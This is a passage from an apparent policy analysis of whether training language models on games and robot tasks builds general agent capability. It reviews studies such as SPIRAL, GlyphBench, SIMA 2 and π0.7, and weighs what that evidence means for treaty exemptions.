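Xie and colleagues stress that their model beat MM-Eureka in geometry by 28.7 points. Nearly all of that gap comes from one of the two geometry tests, where MM-Eureka scored 3.8 per cent and the original model scored 45.6. A drop that large looks more like a failure to give answers in the expected form than a lack of geometry knowledge. MM-Eureka was slightly ahead on the other test. It is safer to conclude from the table that two simple games helped this model about as much as a large set of mathematics problems did.

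Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, had models play complete games against themselves, as AlphaZero did. The games were tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation and Kuhn poker, a two-player game with three cards. Training took 400 updates of 128 samples each on eight H100 chips. It raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with four billion weights that had only been pretrained, from 34.0 to 44.5 per cent on eight tests, six of them in mathematics. Training the same model to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model raised its average only to 39.7 per cent.

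Self-play needs one adjustment here, because the same model plays both sides and one side may have an advantage. The player who moves first in tic-tac-toe wins more often, for example, so a win from that position deserves less credit. Liu and colleagues keep a running average *b* of the results for each role in each game. After a game with result R, they compute

b ← αb + (1 − α)R  and  A = R − b

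where α (alpha) sets how slowly the average changes. They use A, the result relative to what that role usually gets, in place of R in the update. Without this correction the models gradually stopped reasoning. The text they wrote before each move shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and their scores on the reasoning tests fell too.

Kuhn poker illustrates what the models might be learning. A player who holds the jack, the lowest card, and faces a bet will lose 2 chips by calling and 1 by folding. A trained model writes out both cases, compares the expected values and folds. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to look for such habits in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the models worked case by case in 72 per cent of games and 71 per cent of solutions. They calculated expected values in 78 per cent of games but only 28 per cent of solutions, presumably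 because few of the problems require it. These figures are consistent with a habit transferring from poker to mathematics, but they don't prove it, since the model's pretraining text would have contained plenty of mathematics worked out case by case.

In the broadest experiment so far, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (*GlyphBench*, September 2026) drew more than 360 game tasks as grids of text characters and trained one model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 100 of them. Training consisted of 100 updates with 1,024 attempts each. On new instances of the same tasks, the model's average score rose from 0.012 to 0.319 on a scale from −1 to 1.

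They then tested the model on *Reasoning Gym*, a library of over 100 programs that generate and mark puzzles in subjects from algebra to graph theory. For comparison, they used the same method to train two more copies of the original model, one on 100 mathematics problems and the other on 100 programming problems. Each model answered 3,100 puzzles three times. The original model got 56.04 per cent right, the code-trained one 58.98, the mathematics-trained one 62.29 and the game-trained one 63.48.

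The lead over mathematics is fragile. It is 1.19 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.38 to 2.02, and the interval doesn't account for variation between training runs, because Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained each model only once. When they limited answers to a shorter length, the mathematics-trained model did better or the two were too close to separate. The comparison may also have favoured games, because a game can generate new situations indefinitely while the 100 mathematics problems stayed the same. Even so, training on games produced scores close to those from training on mathematics, on a test made up mostly of things other than games.

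### Whether the game matters

A model might improve after game training for reasons that have little to do with the game. In *Spurious Rewards*, a 2025 paper, Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with random rewards, and its score on a standard mathematics test rose by about 21 points. Correct rewards raised it by about 29. Random rewards did little or nothing for models from other families, such as Llama. The likely explanation is that this Qwen model already had useful habits from pretraining and that almost any reinforcement learning brought them out. Most of the game experiments also use Qwen models.

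Xie and colleagues tested this directly by repeating the Snake training with randomly chosen moves marked as correct. The average score across mathematics, geometry and block scenes rose only from 49.1 to 49.4 per cent, whereas correct labels raised it to 62.3 per cent. In this experiment, then, the model had to learn something about the game to improve. In a less direct control by Liu and colleagues, training against an opponent that moved at random made the model worse. This result is harder to interpret because a random opponent changes the difficulty of the game as well as the quality of the reward.

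Another ablation is less favourable to the games. The prompts for Snake included mathematical advice written by GPT-4o, such as finding the nearest apple by Manhattan distance (the number of horizontal steps plus vertical ones). Without this advice, the average score fell from 62.3 (or 61.4, according to the paper's running text) to 59.5, so most of the overall gain remained. In mathematics alone, however, the score was 47.7 before training, 48.0 after training without the advice and 49.4 with it. The rise of 0.3 without the advice could easily be chance. The evidence that Snake by itself teaches mathematics is therefore weak, much weaker than the evidence that it helps with geometry and block scenes.

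Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Gym*, report an odd result that does not favor games. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on one category of puzzle at a time and tested them on other categories. The games were mostly single-player puzzles. For each test, the table compares training on games with the best other training they report.

| Test | Before | After games | After the best other training |
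|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 23.8 | 45.6 | 52.9 (algorithms) |
| Cognition puzzles | 11.6 | 24.7 | 24.9 (logic) |
| Geometry | 0.8 | 6.8 | 23.2 (algorithms) |
| Graphs | 19.8 | 22.5 | 28.9 (logic) |
| ARC (puzzles on coloured grids) | 6.5 | 4.3 | 4.2 (algebra) |

The model gained almost 22 points in algebra, which is a large improvement, but it hardly learned the games. Its reward levelled off early, and in a related experiment its accuracy on a game left out of training rose from zero to 3.3 per cent. It therefore can't have acquired much skill from the games to use in algebra. It probably learned to think before answering and to present its answer properly, which it could have learned from any of the categories.

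More recent work supports this explanation. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, questions from the web and ordinary chat requests. Every training run improved the model's mathematics and programming by similar amounts. Its score on a programming test rose by 24.4 points after training on mathematics and by 23.8 after training on chat, although the mathematics problems involved almost no programming. Errors of reasoning also became less common, so the improvement wasn't just tidier answers. If the subject of training matters so little, games are one of many things a developer could use.

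Games still matter, since a developer may have an unlimited supply of game positions but only a few good mathematics problems. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) trained a model with seven billion weights on logic puzzles alone, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. The share of a set of hard olympiad problems that the model could solve in at least one of 32 attempts rose from 16 per cent to 36 per cent, though neither stage included any mathematics. The general question of how far reinforcement learning transfers beyond its training domain is "actively debated", according to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026).

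### Tricks and strategies

Reward for winning has an obvious weakness as a teacher of general skills. A poker player can win by remembering that a king beats a queen or by working out expected values, and the reward is the same. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, argue that self-play of SPIRAL's kind therefore teaches a mixture of useful reasoning and tricks that work in only one game. Their solution is to change the reward. GPT-4 reads the model's reasoning in a sample of the games and gives it two marks. The first, φ (phi), runs from 0 to 1 and is high if the reasoning uses general ideas such as probability. The second, ψ (psi), runs from −1 to 1 and is high if the reasoning deepens and adapts as the game goes on. Games that GPT-4 doesn't read get the average marks of their batch. The update then uses

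A′ = A·φ + 0.2·ψ

in place of A. In the games that GPT-4 reads, reasoning that depends on tricks gets a low φ, so a win achieved that way has little effect on the model.

Feng and colleagues trained the same four-billion-weight model on the same three games in about 30 GPU-hours, with roughly $100 of marking by GPT-4. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, doubled from three of the 30 problems to six. They also retrained SPIRAL with its official code. This training lowered the model's score on AMC-23, another small competition test, from 50 to 45 per cent, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported a gain of 19 points. It raised the score on a third test, Minerva Math, from about 24 to 42 per cent. Training on games probably does improve mathematics scores on average, but the score on any one small test is unreliable.

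Stratagem also complicates an exemption for games. The games are as harmless as tic-tac-toe, but part of the reward comes from a general model that grades how well the learner reasons. An inspector who checked only the list of games would miss this. If φ and ψ had enough weight in the reward, the game would be little more than a source of topics to reason about.

A good strategy can also fail on variants of the puzzle it was learned on. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, gave a model with seven billion weights the source code of a function and a string of characters, and asked for two inputs that would produce the string. After training on 50,000 such puzzles, the model got about 90 per cent right, even on functions it hadn't seen. It usually worked backwards from the output step by step, as a person would. Pang and Wang then made the puzzles harder. The model still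 scored over 80 per cent when it had to find more answers, but 6 per cent when the functions produced strings of a different length from their inputs. In most of its failures, it had stopped working backwards and was guessing whole strings until it ran out of space to write.

Pang and Wang's simple remedy was to add an equal number of puzzles that had exactly one answer, which made working backwards more reliable. These puzzles were no harder than the others and were less like the test, yet the model kept to its strategy far more often, and its accuracy on the hard versions recovered considerably.

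These were string puzzles, so the result applies to games only by analogy. But it suggests that practice on one kind of task can produce a skill that only looks general, and that a little variety can make the skill much more robust. Training a language model on a hundred games is therefore more likely to make it a better general agent than training it on one, even if it uses no more computation.

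### What carries over

Some of the gain comes from learning how to answer. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) is the clearest example. It trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on simplified versions of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and of Tetris, played on a four-by-four board with two kinds of block. It tested the model on several unrelated tasks, including Blocksworld, a planning problem about stacking blocks, and WebShop, a simulated online store where the model has to find and buy a product that fits a request.

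| Test | Before | After Sokoban | After Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, described in words | 64.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
| Blocksworld, laid out in one dimension | 17.9 | 32.7 | 21.5 |
| Blocksworld, laid out in two dimensions | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| WebShop | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |
| School mathematics | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| Database queries | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |

WebShop is the most important row for a regulator because it tests shopping on the web, which is an agent's job rather than a puzzle. The score nearly tripled after training on Sokoban. But with a differently worded prompt, the original model scored 37.9 and the trained models scored between 41.8 and 43.8, so most of the apparent gain disappears when the original model gets instructions that suit it better. The remaining four to six points may reflect a real improvement at acting over several steps, or just more familiarity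 with this sort of exchange.

There is better evidence that games improve spatial skills. Training on Sokoban more than tripled the model's Blocksworld score when the blocks were shown as a two-dimensional layout, but had no effect when the same kind of problem was described in words. The model seems to have become better at reading a grid but not much better at planning. Xie and colleagues found a similar pattern. Snake, which takes place on a grid, helped most with questions about coordinates and algebraic expressions, while the rotation game helped most with angles and lengths. Spatial skills do transfer, but to tasks fairly similar to the game.

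Training can also make a model reason at greater or shorter length. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, answers grew longer as training went on. In Creus Castanyer and colleagues' experiments, the average answer fell from about 12,100 tokens (pieces of words) to 7,700. Their original model hit the length limit before finishing in 22.55 per cent of its answers, and game training cut this to 6.54 per cent. During that training the model could write at most 4,096 tokens per move, which would have encouraged it to be brief. Finishing more answers within the limit could explain much of the trained model's gain over the original. It doesn't explain the difference between games and the other subjects, because training on mathematics and code also reduced the overruns.

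Persistence over many steps is the skill that would matter most in an autonomous agent, and there is little evidence that training on games improves it. Creus Castanyer and colleagues gave the original and game-trained models 500 real software faults to repair, with up to 50 turns for each. The original model repaired 9.6 per cent and the game-trained model 7.2 per cent. On a harder set of 576, the score rose from 7.99 to 8.85 per cent after game training. Neither change is large enough to rule out chance. Scores in competition mathematics barely moved, from 78.55 to 78.42 per cent. Training on a hundred games, many of which require dozens of moves, therefore improved this model's performance on short puzzles but did not measurably improve its ability to repair software.

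Skill at one set of games can carry over to others. After Xie and colleagues trained their model on Snake and the rotation puzzle, its total score on seven Atari games that it hadn't trained on rose from 1,253 to 2,251. The total is a poor summary, because *Ms. Pac-Man* awards far more points than most of the other games and supplied 700 of the 998 extra points. The model's score rose in five games, stayed the same in *Pong* and fell from 9 to 0 in *Breakout*. By contrast, the policies trained from scratch on CoinRun often failed on a new level of the same game.

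### General agents that train on games

Companies have also trained general agents on games at a much larger scale, usually so that the agents can operate in many places. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 is built on Gemini Flash-Lite, a small version of the company's general model. The SIMA Team (2025) reports in *SIMA 2* that the agent learned in three research environments and seven commercial games, including *No Man's Sky* and *Valheim*. It sees the screen as a person would and uses a keyboard and mouse. Most of its gameplay data are recordings of human players, which it learned to imitate.

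SIMA 2 can follow instructions in games it never trained on. DeepMind tested it on the Viking survival game *ASKA*, on 50 tasks in *Minecraft*, and in realistic worlds that another DeepMind model, Genie 3, generates on request. The SIMA Team reports that SIMA 2 comes much closer to human performance than its predecessor did.

Most of the transfer here is from the general model to the games. Gemini's earlier training already covered campfires and axes, and game training connected that knowledge to keyboard actions. The SIMA Team had to mix ordinary Gemini data into the training to keep the games from harming the model's ability to converse and reason. This gives no reason to think that training on *Valheim* makes Gemini better at office work. But the finished system can converse, reason and act in unfamiliar 3D worlds, a wider range of abilities than its base model had. If the test is what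 the finished system can do, game training made this model a more general agent.

SIMA 2 can also practise without human recordings. One Gemini model proposes tasks in a new game, the agent attempts them, another Gemini model scores the attempts, and the agent trains on the results. Because the reward no longer depends on the game's rules or points, a developer could use almost any virtual world to train almost any skill that an agent can practise there.

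*Game-TARS* (2025), a paper from Peking University and the research group of ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, describes a model that learned to act through an ordinary keyboard and mouse. It trained on more than 500 billion tokens of gameplay, recordings of other AI agents and general multimodal data. The model came close to human performance in web games it had never seen and beat GPT-5 and other leading models of the time at shooting games. The paper presents this way of training as a path to "generalist computer-use agents". Because the training data were mixed, nobody can say how much the games contributed to skills outside them.

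UI-TARS-2, which ByteDance also released in 2025, is already a general computer-use agent. It reached about 60 per cent of human performance across 15 games and completed 47.5 per cent of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of everyday desktop work. Its developers used reinforcement learning on games alongside tasks in browsers and other software. They trained specialist models for different kinds of task and then merged them by averaging their weights. As with Gato, an exemption might apply to the game model even though its developers later used it to build a broader system.

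Some open training recipes for reasoning models also include puzzles. ProRL, a 2025 recipe from NVIDIA, mixed *Reasoning Gym* puzzles with mathematics, code, science questions and instruction-following. The leading companies rarely publish full lists of their training environments, so outsiders can't tell how much these companies use games or whether losing them would hinder their work.

### From small models to large ones

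All the controlled experiments used models with between three and eight billion weights, which are far weaker than the systems a ban would target. The effect is probably smaller on stronger models. SPIRAL raised Qwen3-8B-Base by 10.1 points, but it raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, by only 2.0. A DeepSeek model already trained for reasoning gained 1.4. Stojanovski and colleagues found a similar contrast between model families when they trained on mathematical puzzles, which raised a standard mathematics score by 9.7 points for Qwen and 1.1 for Llama.

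The models that gained most had easy improvements left to make. Before training, Liu and colleagues' four-billion-weight base model won only 17.5 per cent of its tic-tac-toe games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, while random play won 24.5 per cent. A model that does worse than random play probably hasn't learned to make legal moves in the right format. After self-play training on all three games, the model won an average of 59.5 per cent across six games. An ordinary instruction-tuned model without this training won 57.6 per cent, so much of what self-play provided was also available from the usual training that every commercial model gets.

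The small experiments could also underestimate what games might do for a large model. A model that already plays tic-tac-toe perfectly can't learn much from it, but it might still learn from longer games. Craftax is a survival game with nine floors, where the player must gather resources, remember places and prepare for later dangers. In Creus Castanyer and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol earned 15.8 per cent of the maximum reward at its best setting. In a single trial, GPT-6 Astra earned 51.4 per cent over 2,304 steps. Even a frontier model therefore has room to improve at Craftax, and the skills involved are closer to those of a long office project than anything in Kuhn poker. A frontier company could also train its model on games for far more than 30 GPU-hours.

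The small-model results show that training a language model on games can affect its other abilities. They are much weaker evidence that games are especially dangerous, since a developer can get similar gains from mathematics questions, which a tool-only regime would presumably allow. The effect on a large model trained for a long time on varied games with long horizons is uncertain. A direct test would train such a model on games alone and compare its performance on unrelated computer work before and after. None of these studies did that with a large model, and the closest small-model study, on software repair, found no clear effect.

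## Robot training, from single-skill controllers to general robot models

To train a robot, engineers can train a small network to do one job with one machine, as they did for ANYmal's walking policy, or they can take a general model that already interprets pictures and text and teach it to move robots. The walking policy is clearly narrow. The adapted general models can attempt jobs they were not trained on, so it is much less clear whether they count as "robotics for specific tasks", which Scher and colleagues' treaty would permit.

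### From simulator to hardware

Engineers use the term sim-to-real for training a policy in a simulator and then running it on a physical robot. They start with a digital model of the robot's limbs, joints and motors, and simulate thousands of copies in parallel. The model is always slightly wrong, because real motors lag, floors vary and nobody knows exactly how a robot's weight is distributed. A policy trained in only one version of the simulator tends to exploit these errors, and the robot then falls over in the real world.

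The usual remedy is domain randomisation, which gives each simulated copy different physics. Let φ (phi) stand for one set of physical values, such as a friction, a mass and a motor strength. Training looks for the network weights θ that maximise

J(θ) = E_φ[ G(θ, φ) ]

Here G(θ, φ) is the expected discounted reward for a policy with weights θ in a world with physics φ, and E_φ is the average over the range of φ values the engineers chose. If the real values of φ lie inside that range, the policy has already been trained in conditions close to those of the real world.

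For ANYmal, Rudin and colleagues drew the ground's friction coefficient from a range of 0.5 to 1.25, and each shove changed the robot's speed by up to 1 m/s. In 2018 OpenAI used wider variations to train a robot hand that turned a block with its fingers. It multiplied the masses of the block and the hand's parts by factors between 0.5 and 1.5, the friction by 0.7 to 1.3, and the size of the block by 0.95 to 1.05. Narrow ranges leave a policy fragile, but very wide ones make it overcautious, because its movements must also work on the slipperiest floor.

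When training ends, the engineers copy the frozen network to the robot's computer. A network trained this way works for only one body and one task. ANYmal's policy has an output for each of twelve joints, so it can't control a robot with fourteen. It can't follow a request to open a door either, because it accepts only a speed and a heading as instructions, and its training contained no text or photographs from which it could have learned what a door is.

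### A language model with an action output

A vision-language-action model begins as a vision-language model, which has learned from web data to describe pictures and answer questions about them. Its developers then add a way to output movement. One common option is to convert movements into tokens, which the model outputs as it would the words of a sentence, as the American company Physical Intelligence did with π0-FAST. The other is to attach a second network, called the action expert, which takes the main network's internal activity as input and produces smooth numerical commands.

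Physical Intelligence's π0.7 (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) combines Gemma 3, a general Google model with four billion weights, and an action expert with 860 million. Together they are about 25,000 times the size of the small walking networks described earlier. π0.7 receives up to four camera views, the positions of the robot's joints and a written instruction. It outputs 50 time steps of movement at once, which is one second on most of its robots, and the robot carries out 15 or 25 of them before following a new set.

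The action expert learns by a method called flow matching. Training takes a recorded movement *a*, generates random noise ω (omega) of the same size, and mixes them in a proportion η (eta) between 0 and 1:

x = ηa + (1 − η)ω

The expert sees the mixture x and has to output the difference between noise and movement, ω − a. Training reduces the squared error

‖(ω − a) − f(x)‖²

where f(x) is the expert's output. On the robot, the expert starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at a time. After five such steps, π0.7 has a usable movement.

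Most of the training data are demonstrations, which people record by operating robots remotely. The model learns to reproduce the recorded movements, so this stage is imitation learning rather than reinforcement learning. Developers can add other kinds of data. According to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), NVIDIA trains its GR00T models for humanoid robots on real demonstrations, recordings of human motion and simulated episodes from Isaac Sim. The first version, *GR00T N1* (2025), had 2.2 billion weights, 1.34 billion of them in its vision-language model.

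### Practice on real robots

Imitation rarely makes a robot faster or more reliable than the people it copies. Physical Intelligence therefore added reinforcement learning in π∗0.6 (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025). The robot attempts a task, and a person marks the attempt as a success or a failure. The reward is −1 for every time step, 0 at the end of a successful attempt and a large negative number at the end of a failed one. The total reward for a success is therefore minus the time it took.

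A smaller network learns to predict this sum from the camera images and the instruction. For each action, the advantage A compares what happened over the next N steps with the prediction:

A = (rewards over the next N steps) + V(situation after N steps) − V(situation now)

where V is the network's prediction. If the robot drops a cup, V falls and the advantage is negative. Amin and colleagues then train the robot model on all the attempts, good and bad, with a text label on each action that reads either "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". When the robot goes to work, they set the label to positive. This did considerably better than a version of PPO, the update rule behind ANYmal's policy.

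Practice more than doubled the number of successful tasks per hour for espresso-making and for folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failures. One robot made espresso for 13 hours, and another folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for more than two hours. A ten-minute box assembly took 30,000 steps at 50 commands a second, and because the training used no discount factor, success at the end counted in full. The time horizon of this kind of robot training is closer to that of training a language-model agent than to that of ANYmal's training, which was only a few seconds.

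The newer π0.7 learned much of this skill by imitating recordings of π∗0.6 models that had each specialised in a single task through reinforcement learning, rather than by practising itself. It matched those specialists on every task tested and completed more laundry and boxes per hour. As with Gato, a law that restricted only reward-based training and exempted narrow specialists would probably allow every stage of this process.

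### New robots, rooms and tasks

Until recently, most robot models did little outside the tasks and machines in their training data. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 follows instructions in unfamiliar kitchens and bedrooms, including unusual ones such as picking up "an object I would use to eat soup". In the strictest test, it folded a shirt with a pair of large industrial arms. The company had recorded people using smaller, lighter robot arms to fold laundry, but never these. π0.7 succeeded in 80 per cent of attempts, while ten expert operators who had also never folded a shirt with the large arms succeeded in 80.6 per cent. The model also gripped the cloth from directly above, which suits the larger arms better than the tilted grip in its training data.

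Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 often succeeds in more than 90 per cent of attempts at familiar tasks, but in 60 to 80 per cent when the task is new, or new to that robot. It couldn't cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when just told to, but it could when a person talked it through each step. The researchers then used the coaching sessions, without any new recordings of movement, to train a planner that gave the same kind of instructions, and the robot did about as well with the planner as with the person.

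They also acknowledge that the training data are so large that nobody can be certain which tasks were truly new to the model. Similar kitchen appliances, for example, appeared in other parts of the data. But one of their controlled comparisons supports the idea that variety matters, because removing the most varied 20 per cent of the robot data hurt performance on new tasks much more than removing a random 20 per cent. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) found that videos of people helped only after the robot model had trained on enough different scenes, tasks and machines. The videos then nearly doubled performance in situations that only they had shown.

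Google DeepMind's models also transfer skills between robots. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), one model controls two kinds of two-armed robot and a humanoid, and each robot can do some tasks that appeared only in another robot's data. The developers ran over 90 per cent of their test episodes in the MuJoCo simulator rather than on real robots. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) announced a successor that controls a humanoid's whole body, including hands that can tie knots. A smaller version adapts to a new two-armed robot within hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. Parada gives no success rates and acknowledges that the robots still need to move faster.

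NVIDIA's GR00T is less consistent in the simulated tests that Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026) collected in *TwinBrainVLA*. Version N1.6 put an aubergine in a basket in 93 per cent of attempts but stacked one block on another in only 5.5 per cent. It averaged 57.1 per cent over four tasks, the same as Physical Intelligence's older π0.5.

### What robot training does to general ability

Most of the evidence suggests that learning a robot task such as folding shirts does not make a model better at programming or scientific reasoning. Training a vision-language model to move robots usually damages its other abilities unless the developer takes care to protect them. If it improved them instead, a developer could use an exemption for robotics to build a stronger general agent.

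*Bring Back Language to Actions* (Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues, 2026) compares PaliGemma, a Google vision-language model, with two robot models that Physical Intelligence built from it. The figures below are percentages, except the caption scores, which measure overlap with human captions on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column is for a blend of PaliGemma and π0.5.

| Test | PaliGemma | π0-FAST | π0.5 | Blend |
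|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about photographs | 53.8 | 9.9 | 8.2 | 48.7 |
| Captions | 33.6 | 1.2 | 9.4 | 29.5 |
| Questions about the state of objects near a robot | 44.4 | 15.5 | 8.8 | 32.3 |
| Spatial questions about a robot's surroundings | 21.7 | 5.7 | 0 | 17.3 |
| Moving objects with a simulated arm | 0 | 88.0 | 96.0 | 93.3 |

The robot models became worse even at answering questions about a robot's own surroundings. Yu and colleagues found a more extreme drop with Alibaba's Qwen3-VL. After training on robot data alone, its score on a test of whether an object appears in a picture fell from 88.87 per cent to 0.04 per cent. The questions are yes-or-no, so guessing would get about half of them right. A score near zero therefore suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers, not just that it had become worse at recognising objects.

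Some of the knowledge may survive when a model loses the ability to write sentences. When Aissi and colleagues asked π0.5 to describe a scene, it produced relevant words such as "kitchen pan" but no sentence. *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026) finds that π0.5 kept more of its ability to follow instructions than an earlier model did. A robot that can no longer write a caption can apparently still understand "pick up the spoon" well enough to do it.

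Researchers disagree about whether mixing ordinary data into the training prevents the damage. *Mind to Hand* (2025) reports that it effectively preserves general abilities, and *Qwen-VLA* (2026) devoted 3.4 per cent of its training tokens to captions, questions and similar material for this purpose. But Yu and colleagues used equal amounts of robot and general data and still saw a steep decline. The three studies used different models, data and action outputs, so the proportion of general data is probably not the only factor.

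Other remedies limit what the robot data can change. A new action expert starts from random weights, so corrections for its early errors can disrupt the main network it is attached to. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) blocks those corrections from reaching the main network, which instead learns to predict movements as tokens. *Actions as Language* (2025) describes the movements in ordinary words and adjusts the model only lightly. In more than 800 trials on real robots, its model could still follow instructions in several languages and attempt new tasks that required general knowledge.

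None of this shows that robot training improves general reasoning. The closest evidence is *Embodied-R1.5* (2026), which trained a Qwen model with eight billion weights on planning, pointing and spatial questions, partly by reinforcement learning. The model's average on tests of planning and error correction rose from 54.2 to 65.3. Its scores on seven general vision tests barely changed overall, though they rose on two of them, which cover university subjects and school science. But the model outputs only text and positions in an image, and separate software moves the robot. Its training also included general visual and logical reasoning, which may account for the gains. In the opposite direction, *Vlaser* (2025) found that data which raise a model's scores on questions about robot tasks may do little to improve its control of a robot.

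An exemption for robotics therefore looks less likely to strengthen language-model agents than an exemption for games, where training did raise some reasoning scores. The damage offers little protection, though, because it can be easy to undo. For each layer of the network, Aissi and colleagues subtracted PaliGemma's weights from the robot model's and split the difference into separate components, D₁, D₂ and so on. They then built a new layer from

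W = W_PaliGemma + α₁D₁ + α₂D₂ + …

where each α (alpha) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of one component to keep. They trained only these numbers. Simply averaging the two models destroyed both sets of skills, but the trained blend recovered most of PaliGemma's scores and still moved objects about as well as π0.5. A regulator applying a test of easy modification, like the one in Sanders and Casar's bill, therefore couldn't rely on what a robot model has forgotten. However, the blend requires the original model, so it mainly returns abilities that its owner already had.

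Developers can also leave the general model intact and use it to direct the robot. Gemini Robotics 1.5 has a planner and a separate action model. If asked to pack a suitcase for London, the planner can look up the weather, choose a rain jacket and instruct the action model to pick it up. On long tasks, the pair often completed nearly 80 per cent of the work, while the action model alone completed at most 44 per cent. The planner's scores on science, programming and university-level picture questions remained comparable to those of similar general models. A test of the action model alone would therefore miss most of what this system can do. Yu and colleagues instead put a frozen general model and a trainable copy inside one robot model, which raised its average score in simulation from 52.5 to 58.4 per cent in one case.

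### General models that write the training

A general model can help train a robot without controlling it. In *Eureka* (2023), researchers gave GPT-4 the code of a simulated environment and a description of the task, and asked it to write reward functions. Software trained a policy with each one in Isaac Gym and sent the results back to GPT-4, which revised the best one for another round. The finished reward functions did at least as well as human-written ones on all the standard Isaac tasks and on 15 of 20 tasks for robot hands. Many bore little resemblance to the human versions. One policy trained this way could spin a pen between the fingers of a simulated hand.

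DrEureka, a 2024 successor, also had GPT-4 choose the ranges for domain randomisation. One of its policies made a real four-legged robot walk about a third faster than a policy trained with human settings, and another kept the robot balanced on a yoga ball. Together, the two systems automated the parts of sim-to-real that had needed the most human trial and error.

The policies this process produces are as narrow as any others. Having GPT-4 write the reward does not teach English to a network that outputs only joint angles. A tool-only regime could probably keep this benefit, since ordinary software ran the loop and GPT-4 only had to write code when asked. Rewards written by GPT-3.5, a weaker model, still matched or beat human-written ones on most of the Isaac tasks.

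In Eureka, GPT-4's weights also stayed fixed. A developer could instead train the language model by rewarding it whenever the robot it was training did well. The simulated robot would then be part of an environment in which a general model learned to do engineering work over many steps. An inspector who looked only at the robot's policy would see a narrow system and might miss the more important training of the language model.

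### A warehouse arm, a humanoid and a car

The treaty's phrase "robotics for specific tasks" describes the job a robot does rather than the kind of AI system that controls it. Packing online orders is a specific job, but a company that uses Physical Intelligence's models for it says conventional automation had failed because products and packaging vary too much. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that π0.6 packed 165 items an hour in a warehouse, and that the same model ran a laundry robot without help 92 per cent of the time. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) explains that customers have been able to adapt the company's latest models to their own robots since October 2026. Each customer's project would fit the treaty's phrase well, but the model they all start from would not. The case for permitting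 work on that model therefore depends on the treaty's other condition, that the research "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". On current evidence, training it to move robots seems to meet that condition, although the drafters might count its growing ability to handle new tasks as a cognitive advance.

A humanoid that tidies a house fails on the ordinary meaning of the words, because housework is an open-ended collection of tasks. The planner for Google's humanoids raises a larger problem, because even without the robot it would be a general model that plans and uses tools. Hansen and Xu's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* says it can search the web, call any user-defined function and pass the physical work to any suitable action model. A tool-only regime could allow a household robot that waits for a person to give each instruction, as in π0.7's coaching sessions. But it would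 need to forbid replacing that person with a general planner, which would take only a small change to the software.

A self-driving car can be dangerous without its software being general. Scher and colleagues list self-driving vehicles among their possible carve-outs, but driving software no longer has to be developed separately from other AI. In 2024, researchers at Waymo built an experimental driving model, EMMA, on top of Gemini, and *GroundingPI* (2026) tests a single perception model on both driving and robot arms. A network trained from random weights to turn camera images into steering and braking would be easy to exempt. For one adapted from Gemini, a regulator would also have to find out what else it can still do and how easily someone could restore the abilities it lost.

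## Whether a narrow agent is a safe agent

The argument for exempting game and robot training from a ban on general agents rests on three premises:

1. Narrow agents do useful work that people would lose under the ban.
2. A narrow agent can't cause the harm that the ban exists to prevent.
3. If narrow training teaches bad behaviour, the behaviour stays within the narrow task.

The claim about usefulness holds up well. The claim about harm is true only if "harm" means loss of human control over AI, because a narrow agent can kill people. The claim about bad behaviour seems true of small networks trained from random weights, but is false of language models in several well-studied cases.

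### Fusion reactors and racing drones

A tokamak is a ring-shaped fusion reactor that uses magnetic fields to keep hot plasma away from its walls. In 2022 Jonas Degrave and colleagues, at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center, reported that they had trained a policy in a simulator to run the magnets of a real tokamak in Lausanne. The policy read 92 measurements and set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils ten thousand times a second. Engineers usually build several interacting controllers for this job and redesign them when they want a new plasma shape. Degrave and colleagues instead described the shape in the reward and trained a policy to produce it. Their policies held several shapes, including two separate plasmas in the vessel at once.

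Traditional controllers still had advantages, particularly in accuracy. The same group reported in 2023 that it had improved the accuracy of the plasma's shape by up to 65 per cent in simulation and cut training time to a third. In 2024 Jaemin Seo and colleagues used reinforcement learning on an American tokamak to steer the plasma away from a common instability before it formed. In 2025 Google DeepMind agreed to work with Commonwealth Fusion Systems on SPARC, a tokamak the company was building in Massachusetts. No fusion plant sells electricity yet, so any benefit to the public is still only potential.

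Drone racing offers a cleaner comparison with people. Elia Kaufmann and colleagues (2023) trained a policy called Swift in a simulator for 50 minutes on one workstation. Swift then flew a real drone through a course of gates, using only the drone's camera and motion sensors, and won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. But it had learned only one track, and it couldn't carry on after a crash as a human pilot sometimes can. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat human champions at a competition in Abu Dhabi, using a single camera and a neural network that commanded the motors directly.

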